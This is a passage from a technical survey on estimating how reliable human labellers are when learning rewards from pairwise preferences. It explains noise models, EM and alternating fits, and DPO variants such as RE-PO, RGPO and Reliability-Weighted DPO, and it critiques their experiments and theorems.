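| 5 | 99.3% | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Overestimating a labeller's reliability does much more harm than underestimating it on hard and moderately easy comparisons, where labellers make most of their mistakes. On very easy comparisons, it does less harm. The two errors are equally harmful at a reward gap of about 3.7, where the labeller is right about 98% of the time.

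### When underestimating β is worse

Some of the exceptions appear in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, where underestimating β had little effect on regret but increased the error in the estimated reward values. That error matters if the goal is to learn how much a person cares about something and not just which route to take.

Underestimating β also affected which feedback the program requested. In one simulation, the true β was 10 for comparisons, 1 for emergency stops and 0.1 for demonstrations, but the default was 1 for all three. This made comparisons look less informative than they were, and knowing the true values was particularly important for choosing what to ask. In another simulation, the default of 10 was too high for every kind of feedback, and the value of β mattered more for interpreting the answers than for choosing what to ask.

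The advice to err on the low side when choosing β also depends on the reward having a fixed size. In ordinary reward modelling, assuming a β of 0.5 when the true value is 1 doubles every learned reward gap, which has the same effect on the policy as halving λ. Underestimating β therefore makes ordinary language model training more aggressive, even though it makes the grid program cautious, unless developers adjust λ.

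Assuming a lower shared β doesn't prevent the reversal either. If the program assumes β = 0.5 for both labellers in the earlier example, A gets a reward of 4 and B a reward of 2. With β = 2 for both, the rewards are 1 and 0.5. Every shared value ranks A first, because the error is in the ratio between the labellers' β values.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found the opposite asymmetry for automatic checkers of mathematical answers. It reports training a small language model with a simulated checker that made its two kinds of mistake at rates of 10% and 20%. A method called backward correction worked well when the developers underestimated the noise but deteriorated when they overestimated it. The method divides by one minus the sum of the two estimated error rates. With the true rates the divisor is 0.7, but with estimates that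 sum to 0.9 it is 0.1, which magnifies every random fluctuation tenfold. Which error is safer depends on how a method uses the noise level.

### Other errors in the noise model

A noise model can be wrong in ways other than its β. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small adversarial change in a person's behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. It also proves that this cannot happen if the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downward strongly enough as the reward's parameters change. The expected squared error in those parameters is then at most proportional to the average KL divergence between the real and the assumed behaviour. In the paper's experiments with grids and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

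Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and do not establish how often the curvature condition holds. They also prove that for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the slope model, arbitrarily small departures from the model can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This worst-case result does not show how often real labellers depart from the model in ways that cause such errors.

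No positive shared β can correct some labelling errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, took multiple-choice questions designed to trigger errors such as the gambler's fallacy and constructed labels that favoured the biased answer over the correct one by three to one. A pooled fit that treats these labels as independent noise assigns the biased answer a higher reward for any positive shared β.

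Their remedy is to set β separately for each comparison. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and the program then uses

β = σ(k·(θ − D)),

where θ is the level of D at which β falls to one half and k sets how abruptly it falls. With labels at three to one, the correct answer wins only if the β for biased choices is less than a third of the β for correct ones. Horter and colleagues report that the resulting models chose the unbiased answer more often and did not get worse at unrelated tasks.

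The method weights choices but does not model how labellers err, because β depends on which answer the labeller picked. Suppose the correct answer has a reward 1 higher than the biased one, and β is 0.9 when the labeller chooses the correct answer and 0.2 when they choose the biased one. The two choices then have probabilities of 0.71 and 0.45, which sum to more than 1. The experiment also used constructed labels rather than real people's choices, so it does not show how well the method would handle labellers who differ in reliability.

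## Estimating the reward and each labeller's reliability together

A program that gives each labeller a separate β usually has to estimate the βs from the same choices it uses to learn the rewards. The usual method is to guess either the rewards or the βs, estimate the other, and alternate until neither changes. The gain over a pooled fit is small when the labellers have already passed a screening test, and large when many of them answer at random or in reverse.

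### Why the likelihood is not concave

The joint likelihood of the rewards and the βs is not concave, and neither is its logarithm. A function is concave if its value halfway between two points is never below the average of its values at those points. A program that keeps moving uphill on a concave function always reaches the maximum, but that guarantee does not apply here.

Suppose a labeller picks A over B 88.1% of the time, a logit of 2. A β of 2 with a reward gap of 1 fits these choices perfectly, and so does a β of 1 with a gap of 2. Halfway between these solutions, β and the gap are both 1.5, so the logit is 2.25 and the fit is worse. Fixing the scale removes this problem, but a similar one remains with the sign. If (β, r) fits best, (−β, −r) fits equally well, and halfway between them every β and every reward is zero, so the model gives each option a 50% chance of being picked. A program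 that starts exactly there never leaves, because the likelihood is flat in every direction at that point.

The problem becomes easy when one of the two is held fixed. With known rewards, estimating a labeller's β is an ordinary logistic regression, and so is estimating the rewards with known βs. Jin and colleagues prove that the log-likelihood is concave in the rewards alone and in the βs alone for a wide class of error distributions, including the Gumbel and the normal. Alternating methods therefore repeat three steps:

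1. Hold the rewards fixed and update each labeller's β.
2. Hold every β fixed and update the rewards.
3. Subtract the average reward from all the rewards. Some methods also divide the rewards by a common factor and multiply every β by it, which fixes the scale without changing the likelihood.

### BoRaEM step by step

BoRaEM, an algorithm by Shejole and colleagues, computes both updates with exact formulas. It is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between replacing an unobserved quantity with its expected value and maximising the likelihood as if that value were known.

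Let d be the reward of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one, so that d is negative when the labeller picks the item with the lower reward. With η for the logit β·d, the probability of the choice is σ(η), whose logarithm has no simple formula for its maximum once many choices are added up. BoRaEM uses an identity that introduces a hidden random variable ω, which follows a Pólya-Gamma distribution:

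σ(η) = ½·exp(η/2) × the average of exp(−ω·η²/2) over ω.

If ω were known, the log-likelihood of a choice would be η/2 − ω·η²/2 plus a constant. This is a quadratic, so its maximum has an exact formula. BoRaEM replaces ω with its expected value given the current estimates,

κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η),

which is 1/4 when η = 0 and shrinks as the logit grows in either direction. The algorithm then runs as follows:

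1. Set every reward to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. Compute η and κ for each choice.
3. Holding the rewards fixed, set each labeller's β to Σd / (2Σκd²), where the sums run over that labeller's choices.
4. Holding every β fixed, find the best rewards by solving a system of linear equations with one equation per item, and subtract their average. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times with the same κ.
5. Rescale the rewards so that their average square is 1, and adjust every β to match. Return to step 2 unless the average log-likelihood has improved by less than one millionth.

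On the first pass, the program has to do step 4 before step 3, because with all rewards at zero, every d is zero and the formula for β gives 0/0.

Suppose the rewards are held fixed and a labeller is right on three of four comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1. The values of d are 1, 1, 1 and −1, so Σd = 2. Starting from β = 1, every choice has κ = tanh(0.5)/2 ≈ 0.231, so 2Σκd² ≈ 1.85 and the new β is 2/1.85 ≈ 1.08. With this β, κ falls to 0.228 and β rises to 1.096. The next round gives 1.098. The estimates approach ln 3 ≈ 1.0986, the logit of the labeller's 75% accuracy.

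If this labeller had been right all four times, the estimates would have gone from 1 to 2.16 to 2.73 and kept growing without limit. The program prevents this by adding a constant to the denominator, which acts as a simple prior and pulls the β of labellers with few answers towards zero. At its default strength, this prior would reduce the estimate for a labeller who was right three times out of four from 1.10 to 0.51.

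The reward update works in the same way with β and d exchanged. Suppose a labeller with β = 1 picks A over B and one with β = 0.5 picks B over A. A plain Bradley-Terry fit treats this as a tie. With both rewards starting at zero, BoRaEM's formula puts A ahead of B by

(1 − 0.5) / (2 × 0.25 × (1² + 0.5²)) = 0.8,

and further rounds raise the gap to about 0.84.

### Two other ways to alternate

Jin and colleagues use gradient descent, taking one small step on the rewards and one on the βs in each round. This is slower than solving for the best values directly, but it works for normal errors as well as Gumbel errors. They start every reward and every β at 1, so the majority usually decides the sign, as in the program by Hosseini and colleagues.

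Instead of a slope, Crowd-BT estimates the probability q that a labeller reports their preference correctly. Chen and colleagues alternate between updating the rewards and updating the q values. For the rewards, they use a method that estimates the likelihood's curvature from successive gradients. For the q values, they use Newton's method restricted to the range from 0 to 1. The scale of the rewards doesn't need to be fixed, because q cannot compensate for a change in their size. Their sign is still ambiguous, since replacing every q with 1 − q and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the likelihood unchanged.

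The flip model is harder to fit in one respect, because even when every q is known, its log-likelihood is concave in the rewards only if every q is 0, ½ or 1. A program can therefore settle on rewards that make correct choices look like mistakes, so Chen and colleagues stress the starting point. They recommend first fitting the rewards with q = 1 for everyone, which works as long as labellers are on average better than random.

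Chen and colleagues suggest starting Crowd-BT with a set of questions with known answers only in the rare case where spammers and malicious labellers predominate. The program then starts each q at the labeller's share of correct answers on a handful of such questions. If no expert is available, they suggest using pairs that more than ten labellers have judged with at least 90% agreement. Shejole and colleagues overstate the requirement when they write that Crowd-BT needs questions with known answers to get started.

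Crowd-BT also adds an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item. Without it, the estimates may not exist. For example, if A and B have won all their comparisons with C and D, the likelihood keeps rising as the two groups' scores move further apart.

### What the theorems guarantee

If we ignore the extra terms that keep the estimates finite, no round of BoRaEM lowers the likelihood, because the quadratic it maximises equals the log-likelihood at the current estimates, up to a constant, and lies below it everywhere else. The likelihood therefore rises until the algorithm reaches a stationary point, where the slope is zero, but this point may not be the maximum.

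BoRaEM's main theorem is that any local optimum of a single round's quadratic problem is close to the problem's best solution, with an error that depends on how well a rank-one table can fit the round's targets. The theorem does not guarantee that the algorithm maximizes the likelihood, or that the estimated rewards and βs are close to the true ones.

The conditions are also very restrictive. Every reward must lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and every β between −1 and 1, so even the best labeller would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. The program breaks the limit on rewards when it rescales them to an average square of 1. Two other conditions conflict. The proof assumes that no labeller's comparisons form a cycle, so each labeller can compare fewer different pairs than there are items. But the constants in the proof also require the number of randomly chosen comparisons to be more than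 a million times the number of labellers multiplied by the number of items. The theorem therefore gives little reason to trust the algorithm on real data, and the case for it depends on experiments.

Jin and colleagues prove that if the starting values are close enough to the truth, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round until only the error due to limited data remains. For Gumbel errors, the starting values must be within half the smallest β of the truth. In one of their simulations, three labellers have β = 10 and six have β = 0.25, so the limit is 0.125, but a start with every β at 1 is almost 16 from the truth.

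This theorem is also too strong as stated, because the algorithm never fixes the scale. If it starts with the true rewards scaled up by a tiny percentage and the true βs scaled down to match, it will stay there however much data it has. At best, the theorem can be true only up to a common factor, which is enough for ranking items.

### Results on real comparisons

Shejole and colleagues compared the methods on two datasets. FaceAge, which Pavlichenko and Ustalov published in *IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (2021), contains 250,249 comparisons by 4,091 labellers, who judged which of two people in photographs was older. The passage data, which Chen and colleagues collected, contain 11,763 comparisons of reading difficulty by 624 labellers in the version used here. Accuracy is the share of all pairs of items that the estimated rewards put in the correct order:

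| Method | FaceAge | Passages | Seconds to fit FaceAge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 |
| FactorBT | 79.16% | 69.47% | 169 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 |
| Jin and colleagues, normal errors | 79.17% | 69.30% | 41 |
| Jin and colleagues, Gumbel errors | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 |

On FaceAge, estimating reliability with BoRaEM corrects the order of one pair in 500. On the passages, it corrects about one in 65, and Crowd-BT corrects one in 50. BoRaEM and the Gumbel version of Jin and colleagues' model use the same formula for the probability of a choice, so the small differences between them come from the fitting and the extra terms. In practice, BoRaEM's advantage over the older method is that it runs faster.

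Errors in the reference ages make the differences on FaceAge even harder to interpret. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that Pavlichenko and Ustalov acknowledge many incorrect age labels. For its own analysis, it reconstructed the ages from the actors' dates of birth and the year of each photograph.

Jin and colleagues had earlier tested a slightly larger version of the passage data. They measured agreement with the true order by Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The Bradley-Terry model scored 0.347, Crowd-BT 0.374 and their own Gumbel version 0.376. Their method was slightly ahead of Crowd-BT here but behind it in the later comparison (0.369 against 0.378), so these data do not show whether flips or slopes describe the labellers better. Jin and colleagues also report each method at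 its best regularisation strength, which a project without known answers could not choose this way.

In a second dataset collected for the paper, 199 people judged which of two countries had the larger population. The three methods scored 0.752, 0.771 and 0.790, where the score is the share of pairs ordered correctly minus the share ordered incorrectly. The 15 countries form only 105 pairs, so the methods ordered 92, 93 and 94 pairs correctly.

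### Why screened labellers leave little to gain

The FaceAge project had already removed labellers who did badly on test questions about faces with large age differences, whereas the original study of the passages does not specify any such filter.

A short calculation shows why this matters. On close comparisons, the best fit weights each choice by the labeller's β. A fit that weights all choices equally extracts only a fraction of the information, equal to the square of the average β divided by the average of β²:

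| Labellers | Information that equal weights retain |
|---|---|
| β typically differs from the average by 20% | 96% |
| β typically differs from the average by 50% | 80% |
| Five in nine have β = 1, four in nine answer at random | 56% |
| Five in nine have β = 1, four in nine have β = −1 | 1.2% |

If β varies by 20% across labellers, ignoring the differences loses as much information as discarding one comparison in 25. That loss would hardly be noticeable on FaceAge, where each photograph appears in about 55 comparisons. If four in nine labellers answer in reverse, a plain fit needs 81 comparisons to get as much information as a fit given each labeller's β would get from one.

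A filter based on easy questions removes the labellers in the last two rows but few of those in the first two. At a gap of 5, a labeller with β = 1 is right 99.3% of the time, so the filter would hardly distinguish them from a labeller with β = 4. The remaining FaceAge labellers may therefore still differ considerably in β. The small gain suggests that these differences have little effect on the ranking when there are so many comparisons per photograph.

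Estimating labellers' reliability is therefore partly a substitute for screening them. Shejole and colleagues present it this way, noting that test questions cost money and many projects have no questions with known answers.

### Adding spammers

To test the methods without a filter, Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers to FaceAge until they made up 44% of all labellers. In separate tests, the spammers answered at random, always picked the same side, or reversed their answers, and a final test mixed the three types equally. Spammers made as many comparisons on average as real labellers. BoRaEM and both versions of Jin and colleagues' model ranked the faces best throughout, followed by Crowd-BT and FactorBT, while the Bradley-Terry model's performance dropped substantially.

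Simulations by Jin and colleagues show how large the differences can be. Nine labellers compared 20 items whose true rewards lay between 0 and 1, with about 300 comparisons each. The table gives the average Kendall's tau over 100 runs with Gumbel errors:

| Three labellers' β | Other six labellers' β | Reversed | Bradley-Terry | Crowd-BT | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.5 | None | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
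| 2.5 | 0.25 | None | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| 10 | 0.25 | None | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | One third of each group | 0.443 | 0.852 | 0.852 |

When all the labellers are equally reliable, estimating β separately for each one brings no improvement and does almost no harm. When a third of them reverse their answers, the plain fit loses nearly half of its score, while the other two methods do as well as before because they flip the reversed answers back. Crowd-BT does about as well as the slope model even though the simulated labellers follow the slope model, so identifying the unreliable labellers matters much more here than describing their errors exactly.

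These tests favour the methods, because a simulated spammer who behaves the same way on every comparison is easy to recognise, especially on FaceAge, where labellers made 61 comparisons on average. A real labeller who answers carefully at first and carelessly later would be harder to detect with a constant β.

### When each labeller gives few answers

Estimating a β for every labeller adds many unknowns. In another simulation by Shejole and colleagues, 500 labellers with β between 0 and 1 compared 100 items. With only a few thousand comparisons in total, BoRaEM, Crowd-BT and the Gumbel version of Jin and colleagues' model all ranked the items less accurately than the plain Bradley-Terry model.

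At the lowest setting, 2,000 comparisons, each labeller gave four answers on average, and weights based on so few answers are mostly noise. The labeller in the worked example, who was right three times out of four, got an estimated β of 1.10, but someone choosing at random would do at least as well 31% of the time.

*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a proof that modelling different reliabilities gives strictly more precise rewards than assuming equal ones whenever the labellers' βs differ. This is consistent with the simulation because the theorem concerns the limit of unlimited data and assumes that the slope model is correct. The paper's formula for the precision subtracts the information used to estimate the βs. The benefit of better weights exceeds this loss when a fixed set of labellers each give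 more and more answers, but it may not when each gives only a handful.

Differences between labellers can matter more than the amount of data. Jin and colleagues ran simulations with about 76 comparisons per labeller and no reversed labellers. When every β was 2.5, their Gumbel version scored 0.807 and the Bradley-Terry model scored 0.820. With βs of 10 and 0.25, the Gumbel version scored 0.882 and the Bradley-Terry model 0.712.

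Reversed labellers are riskier when data are scarce, because the program may settle on the wrong sign. With 76 comparisons per labeller, βs of 5 and 0.25, and a third of the labellers reversed, Jin and colleagues' method scored 0.709 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Without reversed labellers, it averaged 0.805, with a standard deviation of 0.05. We would expect this difference if about six of the 100 runs with reversed labellers had ended with the whole ranking reversed and the rest had gone well.

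The simulations by Shejole and colleagues give little evidence about this danger. In one set, they drew β evenly from −1 to 1, so about half the labellers were reversed and the majority view could not indicate the correct sign. BoRaEM still did well. They also report that starting every β at a negative value works as well as starting at the corresponding positive one, although the updates alone would then reverse every reward. Some further step must have restored the sign, so these scores probably measure how well the method recovers a ranking once its direction is settled.

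## Reliability estimates in the training of language models and control policies

Many people judged each FaceAge photograph, but usually only one person judges each response in a language model's training data. To estimate that person's reliability, a program can usually compare their choice only with the prediction of the reward network or policy it is training, which draws on other people's judgements of similar responses.

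This prediction can mislead when the network is large enough to memorise its training labels, because it then predicts every label confidently and even someone who answers at random looks reliable. At the start of training, the network instead gives every choice a probability of about one half, so no label clearly agrees or disagrees with its prediction. With robots, errors in the reward also change how the robot moves, and therefore which clips the labellers see next.

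### The chance that each label is correct

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine DPO with the flip model of Crowd-BT, in which a labeller reports their preference correctly with probability q. The reward gaps now come from the policy. For each batch of comparisons, the program takes four steps:

1. It computes p, the probability of the observed label if nobody ever flipped. In DPO this is σ(λ·(ρ_w − ρ_l)).
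2. It applies Bayes' rule to find the probability that the labeller reported correctly, c = p·q / (p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)).
3. It adjusts the policy to reduce the loss −c·log p − (1 − c)·log(1 − p), which counts the label partly as given and partly as reversed.
4. It moves each labeller's q a tenth of the way towards the average c of that labeller's comparisons in the batch.

The label pulls the reward gap in its own favour with strength c − p, compared with 1 − p in ordinary DPO. For a labeller with q = 0.9 this gives:

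| p | c | Pull in DPO | Pull in RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.07 |

A label that the policy makes very improbable therefore has almost no effect. If the labeller's q is above one half, c is always larger than p, so training still moves the policy towards the label, but only weakly. Cao and colleagues write that a low c turns training against the label, which is wrong for these labellers.

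The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so p is one half and c equals q for every comparison. The average c is then also q, so q stays at its starting value until the policy has learned something. Cao and colleagues prove that q converges to the true value if the policy already gives the right preference probabilities. That is the easier case, and the theorem does not guarantee convergence when q and the policy are trained together.

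### Gains without labeller identities

Cao and colleagues ran their main experiments on two datasets in which automatic reward models, not people, had ranked the responses. With no labeller identities, they assigned every comparison to one virtual labeller with a single q. In effect, these runs test DPO with a lapse rate learned during training.

The evaluation used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judging model's bias toward long answers. RE-PO raised this rate from 28.5% to 35.5% for Mistral-7B and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B. It also improved on the standard versions of three other training methods. Label smoothing, which assumes a fixed share of wrong labels, did better than RE-PO in two of the eight comparisons.

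The seven-point gain for Mistral required a starting q of 0.9 and steps of 0.1, while seven other settings gave between 30.1% and 33.4%. RE-PO also changes the loss itself for one of the other methods, identity preference optimisation (IPO). IPO uses a squared error to push ρ_w − ρ_l towards a target of 1/(2λ). RE-PO converts this into a probability of σ(2·(ρ_w − ρ_l)/λ), which has no target, so the two versions differ even if every label is correct. Some of IPO's 4.7-point gain on Llama may come from this change.

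To test the method with real labellers, Cao and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences with 227 identified labellers, and gave each a separate q. Compared with plain DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama, and the gains were similar with a second automatic judge. But the comparison did not include RE-PO with a single q for everybody, which had already brought gains of about this size on the other datasets. The experiment therefore does not show that knowing who labelled what made any difference.

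Cao and colleagues checked the estimated reliabilities with simulated labellers. They took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, flipped a known share of labels in copies of a dataset, and trained a small language model on the copies. The estimated q closely followed the true share of correct labels, both for one simulated labeller and for two with different error rates. For the 227 human labellers, the true share was unknown. Most of their estimates were close to 1, with a tail of lower values, and raising the starting q moved the main group even closer to 1, so the estimates partly reflect the starting value.

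### Several labels for the same pair

When several people have judged each pair, a program can estimate reliability from their agreement before it trains anything. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO. Each labeller has a confusion matrix, which shows how often they give each answer when the first response is better, when the second is better, and when the two are equally good. The program alternates between using the matrices to calculate the probability of each of these three cases for every pair and using those probabilities to recalculate the matrices.

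A labeller's reliability score is the average of the three probabilities of answering correctly, so someone who picks among the three answers at random scores about 0.33. The program gives each pair its most probable truth as a label and drops the pairs it labels as ties. It then multiplies the DPO loss of each remaining pair by a weight for how well the labellers agreed. Ignoring those who called a tie, let P be the share of the votes for one response, with each vote counted in proportion to the labeller's score. The weight is

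½·(1 + tanh(1 − H)), where H = −P·log₂P − (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P).

H is the entropy of the votes, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 1 when they split evenly. When five equally reliable people all agree, the weight is 0.88, and when they split three to two, it is 0.51. If the three in the majority have scores of 0.7 and the other two 0.5, the weight rises only to 0.55. The weights depend mostly on how the votes split and very little on who voted.

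The method cannot handle data with one label per pair. A single vote is always unanimous, so each pair would get a weight of 0.88 no matter who labelled it. The program also could not estimate the matrices, because no two people would have judged the same pair.

Huang and colleagues also used MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs. These are the results for Llama-3-8B when they added the parts of the method to DPO separately, together with a simpler alternative that removes the pairs on which labellers had reported the least confidence:

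| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| With agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| With low-confidence pairs removed | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| With inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| With inferred labels and agreement weights | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Arena-Hard is a benchmark of difficult user requests. Most of the improvement comes from the inferred labels, but these also change which pairs remain in the data. The program classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Training on fewer doubtful pairs might explain part of the gain. On Arena-Hard, the labellers' stated confidence worked almost as well as the inferred labels alone. Results for other combinations of model and training method ranged from a 1.1-point drop on Arena-Hard to a 7-point gain in length-controlled win rate on MultiPref.

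The second dataset, HelpSteer2, does not identify its labellers, so Huang and colleagues grouped the labels by their position in the list, treating all first labels as one person's, all second labels as another's, and so on for six positions. The estimated scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70. They take this spread as a sign that the positions capture real differences in how people label. It could equally come from how the dataset was put together, for example if the later positions were filled only when the earlier labellers disagreed.

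RGPO's average score on MultiPref was 0.65, although RE-PO put most of the same 227 people near 1. Both can be right because they measure different things. RE-PO attributes many disagreements to Bradley-Terry noise rather than to labeller error, whereas a confusion matrix counts every departure from the inferred truth as an error, including a missed tie. The very low scores in RGPO belonged mainly to people who had labelled few pairs. Huang and colleagues cite the spread of the scores and the benchmark results as support, but neither measures an individual's accuracy. MultiPref includes both ordinary labellers and domain experts, so a simple test would be to check whether the experts score higher.

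### Signed reliability while a robot learns

Hosseini and colleagues built TriTrust, their method with signed βs, into PEBBLE, a system in which a robot alternates between practising and collecting comparisons of its movements. The reward is a neural network, and each comparison comes from one labeller.

Each training step updates the reward network and the βs with separate losses. The program applies the function tanh to each β, which gives very consistent labellers similar values, and then divides the βs by the largest. In the loss for the reward network, it multiplies each comparison by a weight proportional to the size of the labeller's β. At the same prediction error, a labeller whose β has fallen to 0.3 influences the reward about 0.09 times as much as one with β = 1, compared with 0.3 times as much without the weight. This removes the influence of random labellers sooner, but it also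 gives moderately reliable ones less influence than the slope model alone would.

The tests used four simulated labellers, of whom three had β = 1 and the fourth had either −1 or 0. Hosseini and colleagues compared TriTrust with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that guard against individual wrong labels without considering who gave them. When the fourth labeller reversed every preference, the results on two of the tasks were:

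- A robot arm that had to sweep an object into a hole succeeded about 85% of the time with TriTrust and about half as often with RIME. PEBBLE and MCP hardly ever succeeded. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time.
- A simulated cheetah reached a score of about 800 with TriTrust, while the best of the other three methods reached 570.

The differences were much smaller when the fourth labeller answered at random, because random answers partly cancel out, while reversed answers all push the reward in the same wrong direction. If β is allowed to be negative, a reversed labeller can be more useful than a random one. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, TriTrust scored 533 with two reliable labellers, two random and one reversed, but 263 when another random labeller replaced the reversed one. The group with the reversed labeller scored higher in three of four such pairs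 of groups, though each score averages only five runs.

None of the three rival methods estimates a labeller's reliability, so these comparisons do not show whether TriTrust's formula matters. One further test replaced β with Crowd-BT's q in the same reward network. On the walking task, this version levelled off at about 850 and later fell to about 700, while TriTrust stayed at about 950. This result favours the slope model, but the simulated labellers also followed that model.

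Because the labellers were simulated, Hosseini and colleagues could compare the estimated βs with the true ones. The signs were correct in the sweeping and cheetah tasks. Each labeller behaved the same way throughout training. In a separate simulation without a robot, they included a labeller who reversed a quarter or half of the answers at random. The estimated β was near zero or slightly positive, so the program gave this labeller's answers little weight.

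### A separate weight for each comparison

Many datasets do not record who labelled what. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, drop the labeller altogether and give each comparison its own weight w between 0 and 1. The probability of the observed label is then

w·p + (1 − w)·(1 − p),

where p is again the probability from the policy. This is the flip model with a different q for every comparison. A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, ½ makes the label irrelevant, and 0 reverses it.

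There are as many weights as labels, so the data alone cannot determine the weights. Whenever p is below one half, the likelihood is highest at w = 0, so maximising the likelihood alone would mean treating every disagreement with the policy as a labelling error. Luo and colleagues therefore assume that most comparisons are correct and add a penalty for lowering a weight below 1. The penalty grows as the weight falls but eventually levels off, so strong enough evidence can still reverse a label. They resolve the sign ambiguity by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which takes every label as correct.

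After that first fit, the program takes the reward of the option the labeller preferred, subtracts the reward of the other option, and divides this gap by a standard deviation that outliers barely affect. In the language-model experiments, a label kept its full weight unless the scaled gap was below −0.85. The first update gives a weight of 0.91 at a scaled gap of −1, 0.66 at −2 and 0.60 at −3. The program then continues training with these weights and recalculates them along the way. With the settings in these experiments, no weight fell to ½, so the program gave suspicious labels less weight but did not reverse any.

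Luo and colleagues also work out how accurately a flipped label can be detected from that label alone. Suppose the true reward gap d is known and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Even the best rule then misjudges whether it was flipped with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 0.7% at a gap of 5. Flips are usually rarer. If one label in ten is flipped, a label that contradicts the true rewards is more likely to be a flip than an honest mistake only when the gap exceeds log 9, or about 2.2. Finding every flip among n comparisons requires gaps of roughly log n, which is about 10 for a dataset of 20,000. No method can therefore identify most wrong labels on close pairs when each pair has only one label.

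### Better detection without a better policy

In simulations with a reward that was a weighted sum of features, the method found most of the obvious errors. When only comparisons with a gap of at least 3.5 could be flipped, it marked 95% of the flipped labels and 0.8% of the sound ones. The language-model test was harder. Luo and colleagues took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI models, flipped up to 30% of the labels at random, and trained a small model on them. A reward model then judged its answers against those of a model trained by DPO on the unflipped labels:

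| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO corrected for the known flip rate | PLC-DPO | Reliability-Weighted DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO mixes each label with its reverse, in proportions that depend on the policy's reward gap. Both PLC-DPO and Reliability-Weighted DPO performed well despite the flipped labels. Reliability-Weighted DPO lowered the weight of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the unflipped ones. PLC-DPO corrected flipped labels no more than unflipped ones, yet its policies were just as good, so locating the wrong labels more accurately did not produce a better policy in this experiment. Both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no labels had been flipped, which suggests that some of their benefit has little to do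 with the added errors.

Luo and colleagues added the flips themselves, so they could check the weights against the labels they had flipped. But random flips do not resemble an unreliable person's mistakes, which would cluster in that person's comparisons. A method with one weight per comparison cannot use such clusters, whereas a method with labeller identities could give a doubtful label less weight if the same person had often been wrong before.

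### Reliability judged by a language model

None of these methods can detect a bias shared by most labellers, because the network learns the bias and its predictions then agree with the biased labels. Horter and colleagues use a separate language model to look for such errors, and its ratings set the β for each comparison.

Horter and colleagues had two collections of questions. For the smaller one, which has 205 questions, they used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking to rate how likely each choice was to reflect a bias. For the larger one, which has about 30,000 test cases, they used the much smaller Mistral-7B to pick the more biased answer in each pair, and gave it each pair in both orders. On some kinds of bias the model's picks were systematically backwards, so they used 20 checked examples of each kind to decide when to reverse its picks.

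The rating applies to the chosen answer, not the question. In a well-known question, people read about a politically active woman called Linda and choose whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many pick the second, although it cannot be more probable. Someone who picks the first keeps a high β, even though the question is easy to get wrong. Horter and colleagues contrast this with work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, which lowers β for whole comparisons that seem difficult, based on signals such as the time a labeller spent. That approach would also give less weight to people who answered a difficult question correctly.

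Because Horter and colleagues constructed the labels from known correct and biased answers, they could check the ratings against a key. They also used part of it to choose how sharply β should fall as the rating rises. A language model that can tell which of two answers is biased has more or less answered the question itself, so much of the benefit may come from its knowledge rather than from better use of the labels. Open-ended responses have no such key, and the language model may share the labellers' biases.

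### Reliability that depends on the topic

A doctor may judge medical answers very well and legal ones poorly. Suppose a labeller has β = 4 on medical questions and β = 0.5 on legal ones, and judges equal numbers of both, always with a reward gap of 1. This labeller is right 80% of the time overall, and a constant β of 1.4 would give the same accuracy. But 1.4 is almost three times the true value for legal questions and about a third of the true value for medical ones.

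The natural remedy is to replace βⱼ with a function βⱼ(x) of the labeller and the question. Hosseini and colleagues describe two attempts at this, both of which they distinguish from their own constant β:

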